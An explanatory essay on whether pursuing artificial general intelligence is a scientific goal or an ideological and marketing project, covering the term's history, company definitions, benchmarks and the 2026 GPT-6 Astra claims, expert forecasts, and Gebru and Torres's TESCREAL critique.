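# Is Pursuing AGI a Scientific Goal or an Ideological and Marketing Project?

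## What is AGI, and who set out to build it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a very wide range of mental tasks about as well as people or better. Researchers and companies have never agreed on an exact definition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the largest AI developers, say they aim to build AGI, and many engineers and safety researchers think it is achievable, perhaps soon. Other scholars reject that aim. The best known are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the philosopher Émile P. Torres, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Between them, they argue that AGI is not a scientific concept, that ideology and money drive its pursuit, and that a system meant to do everything is unsafe by design.

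Some other terms recur in the dispute. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Many writers now conflate it with AGI, although how many kinds of task a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the earliest large language models (LLMs), which were general though barely articulate. An LLM is a system trained to predict text. Predicting text well requires learning grammar and a good deal about the world, so a single model can draft a letter, answer a chemistry question and write code. LLMs are the basis of current chatbots and of agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers compare these systems using benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. An existential risk is a risk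 of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. With AGI, people mostly fear that a very capable system will escape human control.

### Where the term came from

The goal of building AGI is older than the term. John McCarthy and the other organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where artificial intelligence began as a field, hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. That proved very hard. Pei Wang, a long-standing AGI researcher, writes in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction he still updates, that most researchers turned to specialised problems in the 1970s and 1980s.

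The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper warning about war. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it to mean AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, because he was concerned with whether they could replace people. He argued that people limit how fast a country can arm, because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes resist being sent to war. Machines that could run a mine or a factory, fly an aircraft and plan a battle would remove that limit, and rival states would then feel pressure to build up their forces first.

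Today's usage has a separate origin. In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but that implied existing programs were "weak", and philosophers already used the term when debating whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General" also echoed the g factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel still had reservations about the new term, because he thought that no real system would ever be totally general and that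 nobody had a completely clear idea of what intelligence means.

In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) took as their motto the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's complaint that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". In the first chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they admitted that colleagues treated their project rather like a perpetual motion machine. They replied that physics rules out perpetual motion, whereas nothing in known science rules out AGI, so AGI was "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one. This argument implies that AGI is possible in principle, but gives no guidance on which design would work or when. The editors acknowledged that none of the approaches in the book had been very successful, and that the approaches contradicted each other so much that a good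 share of the contributors had to be wrong.

The community was small, with about 40 researchers at its first workshop in 2006. It started its own conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Its members agreed that researchers should study intelligence as a whole but disagreed about what they were trying to build. Some wanted to copy the structure of the brain, some to reproduce human behaviour, and others to implement abstract principles of rational action. Wang points out that the best route to one of these goals is usually a poor route to another. The term was therefore already vague, as critics now say it is, before any large company had a use for it.

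Legg took the idea into industry in 2010, when he founded DeepMind in London with the neuroscientist and games designer Demis Hassabis and the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. A profile republished by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes Hassabis at a conference in San Francisco that August, hesitating mid-sentence before he named AGI as what DeepMind's founders wanted to build. The hesitation fits the period. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

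Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI was founded the next year, partly in reaction. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), OpenAI's founders worried about existential risk and trusted a nonprofit most to build and safeguard AGI, whereas Google, which then had the leading laboratory, was a for-profit company. OpenAI's original case for building AGI therefore rested partly on concern about who else might build it.

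### The case for building it

Hassabis and Legg present AGI as a scientific project. DeepMind's early motto was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The first half concerns understanding intelligence. Hassabis, who has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, thinks that trying to build a mind is one of the best ways to find out what a mind consists of, and that comparing an artificial mind with our own may show what is peculiar to ours. He treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence can exist, so he reserves the word AGI for a system with all the brain's cognitive capacities, including invention. One test he has proposed is to give a system only the physics that Einstein had in the years before general relativity and see whether it arrives at the theory. Legg sets a lower bar, which he calls minimal AGI, for an artificial agent that can do the kinds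 of mental tasks expected of a typical person.

The second half of the motto concerns discovery, where DeepMind has results. Its system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years, and Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold supports the case for AGI by showing that AI can speed up science a great deal, but it is a specialised system, the kind that early AGI researchers defined themselves against. Building a capable machine also does not guarantee the understanding that DeepMind promises in the first half of the motto, since engineers can train a model that performs well without being able to explain how it works.

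OpenAI's reasons are more practical. It published its Charter in April 2018, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), which covers contract terms that once tied Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." and states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Like Gubrud's, this definition is based on replacing human labour and does not mention how a mind works. It is also more testable than most, at least in principle, because one could list occupations and compare human and AI performance in each. But it does not specify whether physical work counts, or whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages.

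Officially, building AGI is only a means to that mission. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve the same outcome. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, as saying that the true mission is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it. OpenAI's reason for building AGI itself, according to the Charter, is that a group that wants to influence how AGI affects society must be at the cutting edge, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. OpenAI saw that this reasoning could feed a race, so it pledged to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

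Sam Altman, the chief executive, made the fuller argument in 2023 in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which defines AGI more loosely as AI systems "that are generally smarter than humans". Altman expected AGI to increase abundance, speed up the economy, help discover new scientific knowledge and give everyone help with almost any mental task. He also expected misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption, and wrote that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential, even though some people in the field thought them fictitious. To reduce the risks, he proposed gradual deployment. He argued that releasing weaker systems first gives institutions time to adapt and lets the developer learn from mistakes while the stakes are low, so nobody has to get everything right in one attempt. OpenAI would change course if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits.

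Altman's reasoning is weakest where he gives the size of AGI's benefits as the reason that stopping it forever is neither possible nor desirable. Large benefits may well make a permanent stop undesirable, but they affect whether governments could enforce one only indirectly, by making people want to cheat. The essay also relied on OpenAI's structure at the time, which capped shareholders' returns and let a nonprofit override commercial interests. In October 2025 OpenAI added a note saying that its account of that structure was out of date.

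In 2026 OpenAI kept its mission but dropped much of what had accompanied it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but he used the term only twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter, and did not define it. He left out the pledge to stop and assist a rival. Instead, he wrote that he expected periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is a much weaker commitment. His main worry had become the concentration of power in a few companies that control superintelligence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) carried the subtitle "Less AGI, more power question".

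Six weeks later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, and that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. A personal AGI sounds like a product that people use for their own ends, while the Charter's AGI outperforms people at most paid work. One machine could fit both descriptions, but Altman and Pachocki do not explain how the two fit together.

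The meaning of "AGI" became looser still in the autumn. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman said in September he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Willison remarked the same month that "recursive self-improvement", AI that speeds up its own development, seemed to be the company's new AGI. By 30 November, Altman and Brockman had turned to superintelligence, calling in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose where the first limit should lie or who should check it.

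### Other names for the goal

Some people who expect very capable AI avoid the word AGI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, finds it imprecise and loaded with science fiction and hype. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote of "powerful AI" instead and listed its properties. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote worker does, and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at many times human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The list is more useful than a label because one can check several of the items separately. The central item is still vague, since there is no agreed test for being smarter than a Nobel laureate, and a system might meet some items years before the others.

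Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, objects to the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, and seems general to us only because we cannot conceive of the problems we cannot solve. In December 2025 he argued that if the optic nerve carries a million on-or-off signals, a visual task with a yes-or-no answer is a function from a million bits to one bit. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions, and the brain's wiring could implement only a vanishingly small fraction of them. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. By his definition, a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

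The early AGI researchers had already accepted much of LeCun's premise. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that human intelligence is "not all that general", and Wang and Goertzel said in 2007 that by AGI they meant the potential to learn to solve problems in any domain, not the ability to solve them all. LeCun's calculation is therefore an argument against a machine that can do everything, but only a weak one against a machine that matches people across the range of things people do. He instead uses the term "advanced machine intelligence" for systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. This term avoids the doubtful claim to generality and refers to abilities that he thinks LLMs lack, but it includes no threshold for deciding when a machine is advanced enough.

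In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead defined transformative AI by its effect, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Others who study the risks of AI adopted the term, including Ajeya Cotra, who based a well-known forecast on it in 2020. This definition avoids the argument over what intelligence is. Even a collection of narrow systems would qualify if it changed the world enough, while a brilliant machine that nobody used would not. One drawback is that the effect depends on laws, prices and habits as well as on the technology. Another is that historians may recognise a revolution only when it is well under way, which is too late to help someone decide whether a particular model is safe to release next month.

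### Four separate claims

Critics of AGI often make several charges together, but each can be true or false independently of the others. For instance, a company could oversell a sound research goal, and people with no ideology could build a system that nobody can test.

- **Unscientific concept:** AGI has no definition precise enough for anyone to establish whether a system has reached it.
- **Ideological motive:** people pursue AGI because of a family of beliefs about remaking humanity and its future, which Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL.
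- **Sales device:** companies talk about AGI in order to win investment, customers and political favour.
- **Unsafe by design:** engineers cannot show that a system is safe when nobody has defined the uses against which they should test it.

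## Can science define, measure and reach AGI?

Sixteen researchers made the fullest case against AGI as a scientific concept in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that AGI is a poor goal for a research field because talking about it worsens six existing problems, which they call traps. They do not argue that a machine with human abilities is impossible.

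One problem is the illusion of consensus, in which people use a shared term as if they agreed on a goal when they do not. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by paid work, Hassabis by everything a brain can do, and Legg by the tasks expected of a typical person. A company, a journalist and a government minister can therefore discuss progress towards AGI, mean different things by it, and never have to defend their definitions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the way the familiar term hides this disagreement, but not to contested terms as such. Researchers who study fairness in AI, by contrast, know that some mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and they argue openly about which to prefer.

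The same vagueness leads to the trap called "supercharging bad science". Researchers who have not specified what they are looking for cannot tell whether a test measures it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a paper that treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination", a word that suggests the human faculty. They also think that machine-learning papers blur science with engineering. Engineers can show that a tool works by reporting its benchmark score, but scientists have to state a hypothesis, consider rival explanations and say what result would count against it. Papers that present a high score as a discovery often skip those steps. Many also blur exploring with confirming. Trying many things and reporting what worked is useful exploration, but the finished paper often reads as though the team had predicted the result. If the team predicted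 only that a model would be a step towards AGI, almost any improvement will seem to confirm the prediction.

Work on narrow AI has these faults too, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept. They argue, with examples, that AGI makes the faults worse. But they do not compare papers that invoke AGI with papers that do not, so that claim is plausible but unproven.

The other four traps have more to do with how a field picks its goals. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating the choice of what is worth building as purely technical. In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives decide the goal, as when researchers chase the top score on a popular benchmark because their careers depend on it. "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, from variety of tasks to variety of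 data. "Normalized exclusion" is the habit of leaving affected communities, other disciplines and researchers without large computing resources out of the choice of goals.

An obvious answer is to define AGI better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that some researchers have defined it carefully, and say they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps. They still prefer many specific goals to a single one, and they fear that the words "general" and "intelligence" will stoke hype however carefully researchers define them. That fear is a reason to use different terms, but it does not show that nobody can define AGI.

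Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has a more basic doubt about whether intelligence is one quantity that a machine can have more of, as one car has more horsepower than another. If it is instead a bundle of abilities that evolved to suit human bodies and societies, "smarter than people" has no single meaning, and superintelligence is not simply more of what AGI has. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists often explain this by a common cause, the g factor. But *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that the statistical method behind g shows only that a common cause could produce this pattern, and other causal structures could too. This gives Mitchell some support. Her doubt weighs heavily against talk of machines with unlimited intelligence, but less against a definition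 that requires a machine to match people at each ability on a list, because those abilities need not have a common cause.

In June 2026, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied to the charge that AGI is a vague goal by arguing that a distant goal can be clear enough to guide work and become vague only as it gets closer. A walker can head for a mountain range without knowing where the foothills begin. Greg Brockman's experience at OpenAI fits this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that OpenAI had expected a moment everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, and said "it hasn't played out like that at all". Irving's reply is a good defence of the people who began pursuing AGI in 2010, when no program came close under any definition. It does not help anyone who wants to announce AGI's arrival in 2026, because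 whether it has arrived now depends on the disputed details.

### Attempts at a measure

In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they gave an exact formula for it. An agent's score is the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V, where V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. This gives simple environments more weight. No program can calculate K in general. K also depends on the programming language, or reference machine, and Bennett (2025) notes in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that a suitable choice of reference machine can make any software agent score as optimal. Testers therefore cannot use this definition, despite its precision, and later proposals are less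 precise.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grades modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. They rate performance and generality separately. The performance grades are "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person; "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso", at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults; and "superhuman", better than everyone. Generality is either narrow or general. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI. The grades replace a single disputed threshold with several, each defined by comparison with people. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must master. They also excluded physical tasks, so a system could reach a high level even if it could not make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a test proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve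 Wozniak. *Unsocial Intelligence* calls that exclusion unexplained, since physical tasks are no harder to score.

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, objects to measuring skill because a developer can produce skill at a known task with enough data and practice. He defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new tasks. His benchmark series, ARC-AGI, uses puzzles that need very little prior knowledge. In the early versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan, and testers compare the number of actions used with the number people need. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 &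 Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult. A system's AGI score is the average of its scores on ten equally weighted abilities, taken from a standard psychological theory of human abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60%.

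Averaging scores across abilities can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on storing long-term memories. Its average is (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%, which suggests it is close to AGI, but if the weakest ability decides, it scores 0%. The example is realistic, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 could store almost nothing in long-term memory. Which rule is better depends on what the system is used for. Someone asking a single question about chemistry will not notice the missing memory, but an employee who forgets each day's work overnight can never learn the job. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the average.

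### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman said the company had reached AGI, as Fried recorded. He was less definite in the Stratechery interview, where he said OpenAI would cross most people's threshold with the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2026) reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that Huang had already said much the same in March, so his standard for AGI cannot have depended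 on anything new in Astra.

A few days later the AGI Society, which is linked to the research community's own conference and journal, compared the claims with the evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It noted that neither man had given a definition, test or threshold, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. The society therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game onwards. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. These scores show strength across several fields, but they can't be translated into one of DeepMind's levels, which are based on percentiles of skilled adults, because they measure the share of tasks completed.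 Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

The society also warned against pooling the abilities of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society wrote. Even if the proof holds, it does not show that Astra could have found it.

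The most striking numbers came from ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The set-ups differ in their harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described the effect of the same two changes on an earlier model.

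Memory seems to matter more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapted harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting with no extra reasoning, while with the standard harness it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Both tests are defensible. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning handicaps it in an odd way. But deciding what to write down is part of working on an unfamiliar problem, and ARC Prize expects a future AGI to do this under the standard conditions.

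The result surprised the test's designers, who had expected AI to need far more exploration than a person even when it solved a game. Using the adapted harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline, drawn from roughly 500 members of the public, was the median among those who finished each level, so it left out everyone who got stuck. In this setting, Astra has matched people on Chollet's chosen measure, how efficiently it learns from experience. ARC Prize calls that meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games are small, have fixed rules and goals, and always respond to an action in the same way, unlike most of what people have to learn.

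Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever suffice. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney went further and argued that without a stable definition there is nothing to judge Astra against. Her objection holds for an announcement that gives no definition, but it is too strong when someone states a definition first. ARC Prize's definition, for instance, requires AGI to be able to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, so a tester can look for skills where Astra falls short.

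Even AGI's pioneers disagree about what counts as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser, dates it to the first large language models, because people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire Internet. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Breadth, efficient learning and originality are all reasonable criteria, but a system can meet one without meeting the others.

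### Marcus and the ten tasks

Marcus objects to the claims made for LLMs, though he is sometimes taken for an opponent of AGI. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that AGI could bring the revolution that LLMs probably never will. Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI mistake high benchmark scores for the real-world flexibility that was the original point of the idea.

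Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra impressive and took its use of explicit symbolic models, which he had championed for years, as vindication. He saw the robustness of that ability as the key question and expected many failures on open-ended tasks, where answers can't be checked automatically. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his reply to Huang, whom he accused of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

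Marcus has also said what would change his mind. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two agreed that success at eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The AI would have to:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
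- do the same for a new novel;
- write engaging, accurate short biographies and obituaries;
- master the basics of almost any new video game within hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert;
- write Pulitzer-calibre books;
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries;
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

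A panel of judges will decide. Developers may tailor a system somewhat to each task, spending around $1 million on computing and using ten weeks of one person's work, but ten separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage classed four tasks as ordinary adult abilities, two as expert ones and four as the limit of what people can do. Eight successes therefore require at least two from the last group, which is why Forrester's analyst complained that the test looks more like superintelligence. The complaint is fair if the question is whether AI matches a typical adult, but the bet is still the better way to settle an argument because both sides fixed the terms in advance. Astra's results are already relevant to two of the tasks, the video games and the proofs. But its scores on bounded games do not show that it can master almost any game, and formalising a single proof would fall short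 of the bet's standard of 20 successes on 20 papers.

### A theorem about learning

Some critics argue that today's methods cannot reach AGI. Iris van Rooij and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), set out to prove that building a system with human-like behaviour by learning from data is infeasible. They imagine an engineer who can draw examples of situations paired with things a person might do in them. The engineer has to find a program, below a set length, that responds as a person might. The program only has to do this slightly more often than random guessing would.

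Van Rooij and colleagues prove that if some method could always do this in feasible time, computers making random choices could also quickly solve every problem in the class NP. "Feasible" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, including many in scheduling and logistics that seem very hard to solve. Nearly all experts believe that computers can't solve all of them quickly. The proof turns a problem already known to be hard into the engineer's problem. The hard problem is to tell from samples whether some short program fits them perfectly or no short program does better than chance. A method that reliably solved the engineer's problem would also solve this one, because one could run it and check whether the program it produced beat chance.

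Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The proof covers a learner that must cope with every possible source of examples, including ones contrived to be as hard as possible, whereas human behaviour is one highly structured kind of source. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that learning remains hard for such data. They would also have to account for the particular learning system, since each system is biased towards certain patterns and may be well suited to those in human behaviour.

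Guerzhoy's objection defeats the broad conclusion. Planning the shortest tour of many cities is also hard in the worst case, yet delivery firms find good routes every day. The theorem does imply, on the usual assumption about NP, that no learning method succeeds on everything, so developers depend on the fit between their methods and the world. But it does not limit what Astra or its successors can do. It also concerns systems that behave like people, whereas OpenAI's Charter requires only that AGI outperform people at work, which it might do without behaving like them. Showing that LLMs cannot reach AGI would require evidence about LLMs themselves.

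### What researchers expect

Critics often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The sample was 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. The question covered only the scaling of existing methods, so a researcher could doubt that route and still expect AGI soon from a new idea. The answers are good evidence of what a largely academic group thought in early 2025, but they predate Astra by well over a year and are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

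More recent forecasts disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens during the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In November the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

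Part of the gap arises because the forecasts answer different questions. An AI that must win in every occupation is limited by its weakest ability, as in the worked example, while one that replaces AI researchers needs to excel in only one field. The AI Futures Project also wrote after Astra's release, and the institute's panel answered before it. But "virtually all tasks" is nearly as demanding as "every occupation", so wording cannot explain a twenty-year gap. The rest is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve once it helps with AI research. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's work. That evidence is relevant, but it is a narrow basis for predicting the whole economy.

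## Does an ideology drive the pursuit of AGI?

Showing that AGI is achievable would not explain why anyone wants to build it. In a 2024 paper in the online journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argued that a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics drives the race to build AGI. Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children or which traits parents pass on. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until late 2020, when she says the company fired her for raising concerns. Torres worked among longtermists for years before deciding that the movement was dangerous.

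In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises a paper in which Gebru and Torres begin by arguing that engineers cannot test the safety of a system that has no defined use. If AGI makes poor sense as engineering, they reason, something else must explain why so many people treat it as an obvious goal. To find that explanation, they read what leading figures had written, used investigative journalism to trace funding between organisations, and studied histories of eugenics. They found that many of the people who named AGI, founded companies to build it and funded those companies belonged to overlapping groups. They traced these groups back to transhumanism, and transhumanism back to eugenicists. They concluded that the values behind AGI come from twentieth-century eugenics, and that the prejudices of eugenics remain common among the people building AGI.

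The first step will persuade only readers who already accept the safety argument. If someone thinks AGI would be feasible and useful, that is enough to explain why they want it. The historical claims have to be judged on their own evidence.

TESCREAL is an acronym of seven names:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds, and eventually become "posthuman".
- Extropianism: a libertarian form of transhumanism, organised from 1988, that looks forward to intelligence, order and lifespans growing without limit.
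- Singularitarianism: self-improving AI will bring about a "Singularity", after which change will be too fast for people to follow.
- Cosmism: our descendants, including sentient AI and minds uploaded to computers, should spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: a community that formed around the website LessWrong and tries to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can.
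- Longtermism: the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, since most people who will ever live may live then.

### The grounds for a single bundle

Gebru and Torres give four reasons for treating these ideologies as one, beginning with ancestry and membership. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and, as Globaia notes in its guide to the paper, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Early eugenicists wanted to use selective breeding to change a population over generations. Gebru and Torres call transhumanism a second wave of eugenics because genetic engineering and similar technologies might produce "better" people within one generation. The memberships also overlap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was an active Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association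 and helped to found longtermism. Torres added in a public conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, that Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

The movements also share a belief that history is approaching either paradise or ruin. In their view, an AGI with the right values could end disease and scarcity, while one with the wrong values would probably kill everyone. Gebru and Torres call these two sides of the same coin because the same prominent people often predict both and conclude that the potential benefits justify the risk.

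Another ground for criticism is prejudice. Torres found a message from the 1990s in which Bostrom told the Extropian mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for using a racial slur but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim. His list of existential risks in a 2002 paper included the possibility that intellectually talented people would have too few children. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* gives a reason to distrust such fears: Americans in the 1860s worried about Irish immigrants' birthrate, which fell sharply by the second generation. According to Carla Cremer, a former member of the effective altruism movement, the Centre for Effective Altruism also tested a system for scoring people that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

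The last argument that an ideology drives the pursuit of AGI concerns money and influence. Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk invested in DeepMind, and Musk and Thiel later backed OpenAI. Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud.

These grounds differ in strength. The shared membership and the funding are documented, and they help show who started the race. The evidence for the line of descent is more mixed, since effective altruism owes at least as much to Peter Singer's arguments about famine and to campaigns against global poverty as to Huxley. The examples of prejudice are real and ugly, but Gebru and Torres would need a survey or a comparison with other professions to show how common the attitude is.

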